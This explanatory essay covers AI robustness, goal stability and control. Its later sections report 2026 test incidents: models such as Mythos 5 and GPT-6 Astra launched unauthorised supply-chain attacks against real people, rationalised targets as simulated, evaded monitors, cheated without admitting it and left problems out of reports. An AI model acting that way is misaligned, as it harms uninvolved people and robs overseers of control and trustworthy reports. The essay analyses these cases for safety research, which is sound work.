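Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that common image-recognition tasks don't resemble this artificial problem, in which the two labels produce overlapping sets of numbers and the attacker's shift is as large as the difference between the two sets' averages. They measured whether real images with different labels are that close together.

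In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, attackers in experiments can usually change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel. An altered training image is therefore within 0.031 of the original but at least 0.181 from any training image with a different label. The same pattern held in three other collections after researchers removed a few duplicates and very unclear images.

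If images with different labels are always at least 2r apart, a program can be both accurate and robust by giving each image the label of the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the nearest possible image still has the original label.

This proof shows that such a program exists but doesn't show how to train one. It assumes that the program has access to every image that could belong to each label, and it covers only small changes to pixels. New photographs could also be closer together than the ones in these collections.

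The robust training methods that Yang and colleagues tested still produced networks with lower ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy but 0% under attack, while one robust method gave 84.5% and 48.6%. The researchers blame the methods, which worked much better on the training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one robust network's ordinary accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, the original network had not reached a point where one could rise only if the other fell.

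Tsipras and colleagues show that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in some tasks, and Yang and colleagues give good reason to think it is avoidable on common image tests. Neither result shows that greater intelligence must make a system less robust.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

Larger models usually resist disturbances somewhat better, especially when nobody is searching for their weaknesses. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that image models with ten times as many parameters failed about 13 percentage points less often. But this was an average over random changes, masks and corrupted images, none of which adapt to the model as an opponent would.

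*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested language models on text split into unusual pieces. On mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters lost 21% of its accuracy, while one with 14 billion lost 16%. The two models had almost the same accuracy on normally split text, so robustness improved here without much change in capability.

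The gains from scale can also stop early. In *FLUKE* (2025), increasing a model's size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters made it much less sensitive to misspellings, but increasing it to 405 billion brought no further gain. Models of every size still had trouble with negated wording.

Results against deliberate attacks are less encouraging. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes earlier work in which increasing model size helped only slightly on its own. Larger models gained more from training against attacks, but, like KataGo, they improved mostly against the kind of attack they had trained on.

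*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing it took to make three models break their safety rules. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, required 20 times as much as the smallest under one attack method and 2.8 times as much under another. But the attacks eventually succeeded about as often against all three. The extra computing required helps protect a company from attackers with small budgets, but is much less useful against someone who can keep trying.

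Larger models aren't always more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the middle one was generally the hardest to fool. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues the opposite for models that learn a task from examples in their instructions. In its tests, models that were right less than 70% of the time without an attacker had almost no robustness. Above that level, larger models generally did better, although a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outdid one with 7 billion.

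Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model will change its answers under pressure. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), SmolLM3-3B was 68.5% accurate, but it abandoned every correct answer when someone suggested a wrong one. Llama 4 Maverick was about as accurate, at 67.7%, but scored 58.1% on the study's measure of accuracy under pressure, compared with zero for SmolLM3-3B. Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the best in both accuracy and resistance to wrong suggestions, scoring 95.3% on each.

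### Whether longer thinking helps

Giving a language model more time to reason is similar to letting KataGo examine more positions. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this made two early OpenAI reasoning models more resistant to attack. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, in some cases almost never, even without training against those attacks. Other attacks kept working even when the models had more time to reason.

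In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report similar gains in smaller open models. However, more reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could see their intermediate reasoning. The effect of added reasoning therefore depends on how the developer deploys the system. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully protect it, because attackers can sometimes extract it.

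Longer thinking may also help least where a system most needs it. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, because it works best when an attack resembles material from training. KataGo fits this pattern. After nine rounds of defence, extra search nearly defeated the separately trained attacker, but without those rounds, far more search didn't protect KataGo from the original attacker.

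### How far the lesson of Go extends

Go programs show that superhuman skill does not automatically make a system robust. A program can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a trick that a beginner could learn to avoid. High scores on ordinary tests of a general AI system are therefore weak evidence about how it will behave when someone is trying to make it fail.

But the Go results don't show that greater skill caused the weakness, because older, weaker versions of KataGo could be exploited too. Wang and colleagues' attacker also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through training. It did much worse against a still earlier version, but that version had different weaknesses that another attacker could exploit.

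Capability and robustness do not have to trade off in Go. A perfect player would make the best move in every position, including those an opponent had prepared, so perfect capability would also be perfect robustness. KataGo falls short because it plays imperfectly in positions that its training seldom reached.

Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve outside Go. A Go opponent can only choose among legal moves, while a stranger can send an AI assistant almost any text, and the right response is often unclear. This worry is reasonable, but general systems may also have advantages. KataGo's attackers could practise as much as they liked against a frozen copy, whereas a company can limit how often people try its system, watch for repeated attempts and update it. A person can explain the danger of rings to a novice in a few minutes, and a system that understands language,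 unlike KataGo, might learn from the same explanation.

The importance of a rare weakness also depends on whether anyone gains by finding it. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games will hardly ever encounter a ring of stones that it misjudges. A bank that lets an AI system approve payments has to expect thieves to search for a similar weakness, and once one of them finds it, others can copy the method.

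## Whether goals stay stable as a mind grows or rewrites itself

KataGo lost to weak opponents because it misjudged the board, but its goal of winning at Go never changed. A more general system could instead fail by coming to pursue a different goal. The research system in the earlier example began by trying to find out whether a drug works and ended up trying to get it approved. Goal stability means keeping the same goals through learning, self-modification and long operation. A more intelligent mind would probably learn more, rewrite itself more thoroughly and work for longer, so its goals would have more opportunities to change.

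### Goals that no longer fit a better model of the world

Learning can change a goal because the goal depends on how the agent describes the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent has learned classical physics and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so its goal may refer to things that its new model doesn't contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, since an ontology is a model of what exists. The agent has to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan.

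De Blanc worked through a much simpler case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To translate the goal, de Blanc matched the new cells with the old ones so that each model came as close as possible to reproducing the other's predictions of where each move would take the agent and what it would see there. A computer search produced the match below. The last column applies it to a goal de Blanc didn't consider, which is to stand in the third cell from the left.

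| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

An agent with the original goal still goes to the right end, but one that wanted to stand in cell 3 now goes to cell 4. That is correct if its programmer meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if the programmer meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions fitted the same cell in the four-cell corridor, so nobody had to choose between them. The agent can therefore do something the programmer didn't want even though its reasoning contains no mistake.

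De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would require too much computation for large models. Another option is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because perceptions stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc objects that the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and that the agent may manipulate it.

Many goals survive a change of theory. Quantum physics gave a new account of temperature, but engineers still heat rooms to 20°C because the new theory explains the same thermometer readings. Goals that don't depend on measurements are more vulnerable. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, a magazine essay on whether one AI could control the world, gives the example of liberty, which it says was a much clearer idea in the 18th century than it is now. Similarly, an AI told to protect people might have to decide whether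 a simulated human brain is a person. An agent that learns more will meet more such questions, so greater intelligence could unsettle its goals. It would also make the agent better at working out what its designers meant, but the agent would still need a reason to act on that.

### Trusting a successor that nobody can fully predict

An AI that rewrites its own program has to decide whether to trust the new version. If the new version is more capable, the old one can't predict everything its successor will do, and must judge how the successor makes decisions rather than check each one in advance.

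Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this problem using mathematical logic. Suppose an agent may act only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, and it reasons as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if the axioms prove that the action is safe.
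2. Whatever the axioms prove is true.
3. Every action the successor takes will therefore be safe.

The agent can't prove the second step. According to a theorem by Martin Löb, a consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements the axioms already prove. The agent would need to prove this as a general rule, because it doesn't know which actions its successor will consider. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

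The agent could give its successor weaker axioms, since a stronger set can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation could then prove less than the one before, and an agent with ten levels of axioms would run out after ten rewrites.

The Löbian obstacle prevents one kind of agent from giving itself one kind of guarantee, but it doesn't show that goals must change. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor without a proof, much as a person can trust an accountant without checking every sum.

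Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that some agents of this kind would have no reason to rewrite themselves. One such agent plans in advance for every situation it could meet. It gains nothing from a rewrite as long as its results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. But no realistic agent could plan for everything in advance. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, the researchers also had to assume that its decisions never work against each other.

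One of their examples shows how such decisions can conflict. An agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it presses red the other time. Green is then worth $3 on average and red is worth $3.50, so it presses red, although pressing green twice would earn the most. This agent would gain by rewriting itself to press green, which would change how it makes decisions but not its goal of earning money. Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable" to assume that such conflicts don't occur, and they also explore weaker assumptions.

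Relying on probabilities leaves a small risk that each rewrite will change the agent's goals, and that risk builds up as errors do over a long task. To be 99% sure that the goals survive a million rewrites, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in 100 million. This figure assumes nobody notices a change. If the agent or its developers kept the original statement of the goal and compared every new version with it, they could stop small changes from accumulating, as voting on every move did in the Towers of Hanoi.

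### Measuring drift during use

A system's behaviour can also shift without anyone rewriting it. Bing Chat's persona drifted during long conversations, and models that had made mistakes or cheated earlier in a task often kept doing so. To find out whether a model's aims have shifted too, researchers need a way to measure its preferences.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

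P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0 and y has an average of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.32, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If one set of utilities predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are consistent.

To test whether preferences drift, Mazeika and colleagues asked models the same questions after long extracts from software projects. The preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, however much they read. But the models were only reading unrelated code. They hadn't spent weeks pursuing an aim, received feedback on their work or dealt with someone who wanted to change their behaviour.

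Changing the task had more effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either with no task or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The rankings stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, compared with two regions in the video script and none in the other contexts.

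The researchers also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This may overstate the shift, because dividing by a utility near zero turns a small change into a large one. If the divisor rises from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, the exchange rate halves. The researchers also couldn't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in what the model thought the user wanted, since some contexts, such as writing a video script, call for the user's voice.

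Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most advanced of the five models, was the most sensitive to context, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and if there is one, the reason may simply be that more capable models are better at adapting to a task. A change of tone between a news article and a Reddit post is appropriate, but a change in the value a model places on a human life is harder to justify. Trhlik and colleagues compared separate tasks rather than following one system through weeks of work, so their results don't show whether such shifts accumulate.

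### The argument that a capable agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued at a 2008 conference that greater intelligence should make goals more stable. He explains in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) that an agent judges every possible action by its present goals, including changing those goals. If it changed them, it would act on the new goals for the rest of its existence, which usually looks like a bad result when judged by its present goals.

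*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies this to a chess robot that someone wants to change so that it also plays checkers. Suppose the robot plays 100 games of chess a day, and after the change would play 60 games of chess and 40 of checkers. The changed robot would count all 100 games as successes. But the robot has to decide using its current values, which count only chess, so the change would mean 40 fewer successes a day. It therefore has a reason to resist, even if it has no emotions.

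Omohundro allows for three exceptions, in which an agent might change its own goals. It might have a strange goal that refers to itself, such as having a different goal stored in its memory. It might delete part of a very long description of its goals to save space. Or it might adopt a real desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a company's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals to avoid destruction. In most of these cases, the agent changes its goals because doing so serves its current ones.

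The argument requires an agent with definite goals, and Omohundro expects self-improvement to produce one. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could spend all its money travelling in circles without becoming better off by its own standards. A self-improving agent would have a reason to remove these circular preferences if doing so didn't take too many resources.

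Becoming consistent can change what an agent pursues. An agent whose preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago form a circle can break it by reversing any one of its three preferences, and which one it reverses determines which city it ends up liking best. Self-improvement could therefore make an agent's goals stable without preserving any particular goal its designers had in mind.

The agent must also foresee that its goals will change and be able to prevent it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2007) describes drives such as goal protection as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He doesn't claim that an AI must always protect its goals.

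### Whether language models meet the conditions

Language models' preferences become more consistent as the models get larger. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found such circles in less than 1% of cases for the largest models, and more often in smaller ones. When the largest models answered questions in their own words, they picked the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

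Those models only had to say what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models start or complete the tasks they chose, and again found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. More capable models were also more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task. These results count against the hot mess idea that greater intelligence makes an agent less coherent. But the paper cites another study of models' actual choices that found only moderate consistency.

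Consistent preferences are not necessarily goals. A critic can rank a thousand films without trying to get any of them made. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They measured the preferences of seven models and could predict about 94% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The researchers also compared several other instructions:

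| First instruction | Second instruction | Judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor funds an outcome the model ranked high | Sponsor funds an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | Names no sponsor | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no reliable difference to the quality of their work, although the other rows show that the quality could change. The models may not have believed that the sponsor was real, but they did take the prize into account, because they wrote worse entries when it would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices don't show that a model will act on its preferences in other situations.

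Consistent rankings also don't guarantee consistent amounts. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate such amounts on a person's behalf and found that no single set of utilities could accurately reproduce the answers. These were judgements about someone else, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

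Current models would also struggle to foresee changes in their goals. A model that answers differently in a school essay and a video script usually can't compare the two, because it has access to only one of them. In de Blanc's corridor, the agent could believe that it had kept its goal, since one reasonable reading of it leads to the new cell. To notice such changes, an agent would have to keep a record of its original aims and know what they meant.

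Current models normally can't prevent changes to their goals either, since developers control their training. Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to share the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91% on questions it hadn't seen in training.

There are hints that larger models would object to such changes. When the researchers described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, larger models were more opposed to the biggest reversals. The researchers measured this by correlating the size of each reversal with how much the model liked the resulting future. Smaller models have noisier preferences, which weakens any correlation, so part of the trend may reflect better measurement rather than greater opposition. The researchers stress that the result doesn't show models actively resisting changes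 to their values.

Omohundro's argument therefore fits today's language models poorly, but it could fit later systems better. A system would meet all its conditions if it had one clear goal, understood its own workings well and had access to its own program. Greater intelligence would then tend to make the system's goals more stable.

### Whether a mind can ever be fully unified

*God Hates Singletons* rejects this conclusion. It argues that a singleton, a single agent that controls the whole world, could not keep its values or stay unified. Its parts would have to do different jobs and test competing strategies, and they would then compete for resources. Without an outside rival, nothing would force them to cooperate. The essay points out that people change their minds about basic values, that institutions decay, and that MIRI spent many years looking for a design with provably stable values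 and didn't find one. It takes Löb's theorem as a sign that the problem may be insoluble.

This is a good reason to doubt that a huge system made of many agents would pursue one goal as neatly as a chess robot. But most of the evidence comes from people and governments. Engineers can copy a program exactly and compare the copies line by line, which no government can do with its officials. Copies that learn from different experiences may still come to differ, though. Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about itself, but it doesn't make the agent's parts conflict. The failure of one research programme also doesn't show that every design must fail.

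A system can also behave stably despite some internal conflict. A hospital's departments may argue over money every year, yet the hospital can go on treating patients for a century. An AI with internal conflict could likewise pursue the same broad aim for a long time, whether or not that aim is good.

### When stable goals are good for people

Stable goals protect people if the goals are good. Omohundro imagines an arsonist who wants to make a book-loving agent burn books. If the agent protects its goals, the books are safe. A medical system that aims to help its patients should similarly resist a thief who tries to turn it against them.

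The same stability is harmful when the goal is wrong. The sales agent that sold unsuitable insurance to elderly callers would do more damage if it kept that aim for years, and more still if it resisted its managers' attempts to correct it. If its aim drifted, it might eventually stop, but it could just as easily start doing something worse.

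## What this means for keeping advanced AI under control

The best way to guard against an advanced AI system depends on how it is likely to fail. It might have an accident, such as opening the wrong valve one night in a chemical plant it runs and never doing it again. Or it might steadily pursue a wrong goal. If training rewarded the same system for quiet shifts, it might switch off the alarms every night instead of fixing what sets them off, which would be reward hacking. When error-incoherence is high, failures change from one attempt to the next, so they look more like accidents.

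### Safeguards against accidents and wrong goals

Checks that work well against accidents can fail against a system that keeps trying. Suppose two independent checks each stop 90% of dangerous actions. A random mistake gets past both 1% of the time. But a system with a wrong goal may try another route whenever a check stops it. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). When a check blocks a dangerous action, whoever runs the system should therefore stop it and find out why it tried.

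| Safeguard | Against accidents | Against a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the task and voting | Removes errors that vary | Little use, because every copy has the same goal |
| Reversing bad actions | Works if someone notices in time | The system will probably do the same again |
| Testing before release | Shows how often common errors occur | Can miss the goal if the system behaves differently in tests |
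| Limits on money and access | Cap the damage | Cap the damage if the system can't change the limits |

Limits on access help in both cases because they work even if nobody knows why the system fails. But they also prevent the system from doing some useful work.

If Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess theory is right, a superhuman AI would be more prone to accidents than to relentless pursuit of one goal. That would be somewhat reassuring, because copies of it that fail in different ways are unlikely to carry out a harmful plan together. Critics reply that a quite incoherent agent could still overpower people if it were capable enough, just as a large country whose ministries constantly work against each other can defeat a small, united one. The agent might not even try to become more coherent if it could gain more by using the abilities it already had.

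This reply shows that people cannot rely on incoherence as a safeguard, but it does not show that a more capable agent would want to overpower anyone.

### When AI agents exceeded their instructions

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 fit neither picture neatly. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI models' hacking skills when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

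In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. It tried to get malicious code into a project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, it claimed that this person was part of a simulation.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They restarted the task in a simulation and added to the model's notes as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. The more of this information they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its instructions. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run. Even when the notes also included an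 instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real, and all the clearly invalid ones favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. The researchers think the model was probably biased towards finishing its task, though they had little information about its training. If so, it was steadily pursuing a goal that people had given it while ignoring the limits those people had set. Voting among copies would not have helped in the runs where every copy attacked.

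AISI also considers a gap in its own instructions a possible contributing cause of the incident. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions in the same tests, AISI had not told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet.

### How often newer models did this in simulations

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios based on such incidents. Each gave the model a difficult hacking challenge and notes on earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the computers and the internet, so the tests could not harm anyone. The researchers ran each scenario five times and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

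GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 did so in none of its runs, but it was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished trying, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

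Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models. They also looked at the main reason each model gave when it didn't carry out an attack:

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
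| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |

GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but the reasons it gave were mainly practical obstacles, so it may have refrained partly because it lacked the ability. A more capable model with the same attitude to its instructions might have attacked. Greater capability can therefore expose a fault that was already there.

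The later Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, which suggests that developers may be able to make models more capable without making them exceed their instructions. But the later models were also much more likely to recognise that researchers were testing them, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

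Astra's results have the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, it said its tools' responses were fake, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI's researchers still consider the behaviour worrying because Astra broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real. It also attacked in some runs after describing the target as probably real. And Mythos 5 dismissed a real person as simulated, so a model's belief that nobody can get hurt is not a good safeguard.

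Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to attempt an attack. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing, it attempted an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking for permission is useful only if the system has to wait until a person answers.

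### Why fewer failures per task can mean more harm

OpenAI's own results for Astra were more favourable. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised limits. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

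The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI simulated its staff's coding work, while AISI chose hard cases in which the permitted methods had already failed. Like KataGo, a model can behave well on average but badly in rare situations. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, so flags may have fallen partly because the monitor missed more.

Even if the improvement is real, the total number of failures could still rise. At those rates, Astra would receive more flags than Sol once it did about 2.1 times as many tasks. The expected harm from a system is the number of tasks, times the chance of failure on each, times the average harm per failure. Suppose a company replaces an older agent with one that fails a tenth as often, then gives it a hundred times as much work without supervision:

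| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended tasks per month | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failures per month | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average cost of a failure | $50 | $500 |
| Total cost per month | $5,000 | $500,000 |

The number of failures rises tenfold. If the company also gives the new agent more important jobs, so that each failure does ten times as much damage, total damage rises a hundredfold.

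The kinds of failure can change too. Socket reports that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for login credentials, though it had fewer flags overall. An agent that makes fewer small mistakes but gains access to more systems could do more damage.

A higher total number of mistakes doesn't always mean the company should go back to the older agent. If people would otherwise have done the same million tasks and failed at 2% of them, they would have made 20,000 mistakes, compared with the newer agent's 1,000. This comparison is reasonable for correctable mistakes but less helpful for irreversible disasters, since even one may be too many.

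### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Testing can show that a system rarely makes ordinary mistakes, but showing that it will almost never cause a disaster is much harder. Suppose a system fails on an unknown share p of tasks. The chance that it completes n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a given failure rate would produce n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time, testers can rule that rate out with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

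The table shows how many clean trials this requires. The costs are based on $168 per trial, the median for a GPT-6.2 Astra run in a long hacking test, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Highest failure rate allowed | Clean trials needed | Cost at $168 per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | about $500,000 |
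| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about $50 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | about $500 billion |

If a system fails once in n trials instead of never, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so testers would need nearly 60% more trials to establish the same limit.

Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. One copy of an AI system would need about 342,000 years to complete three billion one-hour trials. A million copies could finish in 125 days, an advantage over testing aircraft. But someone would have to create three billion realistic situations and judge what the system did in each.

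Engineers can also estimate the risk from the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent safety systems each fail in one hour out of 100,000, they fail together in one hour out of 10 billion. Confirming each system's failure rate takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. But if 1% of these failures have a cause that affects both systems, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times more often than the aviation target allows. Two copies of the same AI model are likely to share far more than 1% of their failures.

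The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which the system will be used. Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four serious incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe, an average of one per 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. But all four happened in hacking tests from a single partner, after a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, so the average is a poor guide to what a model will do in that situation.

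A superhuman system would meet situations that no test had covered, partly because it would find new ways to do things. AISI's Zero Energy test, reported in December 2026, gives a small example. The models had to take control of part of a simulated company's network that had no planted weakness, and they invented new techniques to do it. No earlier AISI test of this kind had produced such behaviour.

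In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Sol, an older model, never succeeded. The test had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them more access at the start than intended. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 22%. Still, the newer models were clearly more capable and more consistent than Sol at this task.

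That consistency adds to the danger because criminals would prefer a tool that works every time. OpenAI therefore plans separately for people who misuse Astra and for unauthorised actions by Astra itself. The test may also soon be too easy for new models. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI had expected to use it for several months.

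People may also be unable to check a superhuman system's answers. A chemist might confirm within days that a new drug acts on the intended protein, but learning about its long-term side effects could take years. Experts who can't understand a system's designs may not know which side effects to look for. Mathematics is easier to check, because a simple program can verify a long formal proof that no person could have found.

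### What monitoring can add

A company can monitor a system after release as well as test it beforehand. When customers use Astra with tools, OpenAI always monitors what the model does and the reasoning it writes down, which OpenAI says takes a significant amount of computing.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks security rules less often overall. Still, it takes the trend seriously and wants to develop methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

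Records of what a system does are more dependable than its answers about its own behaviour. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. It was the unusual data transfers in July that alerted AISI's staff.

These concerns have already affected releases. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

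The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings on that model. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known problems out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was harder to monitor in some of them. Thezvi argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The worry is reasonable because a model that recognises more tests may behave worse outside them, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it does.

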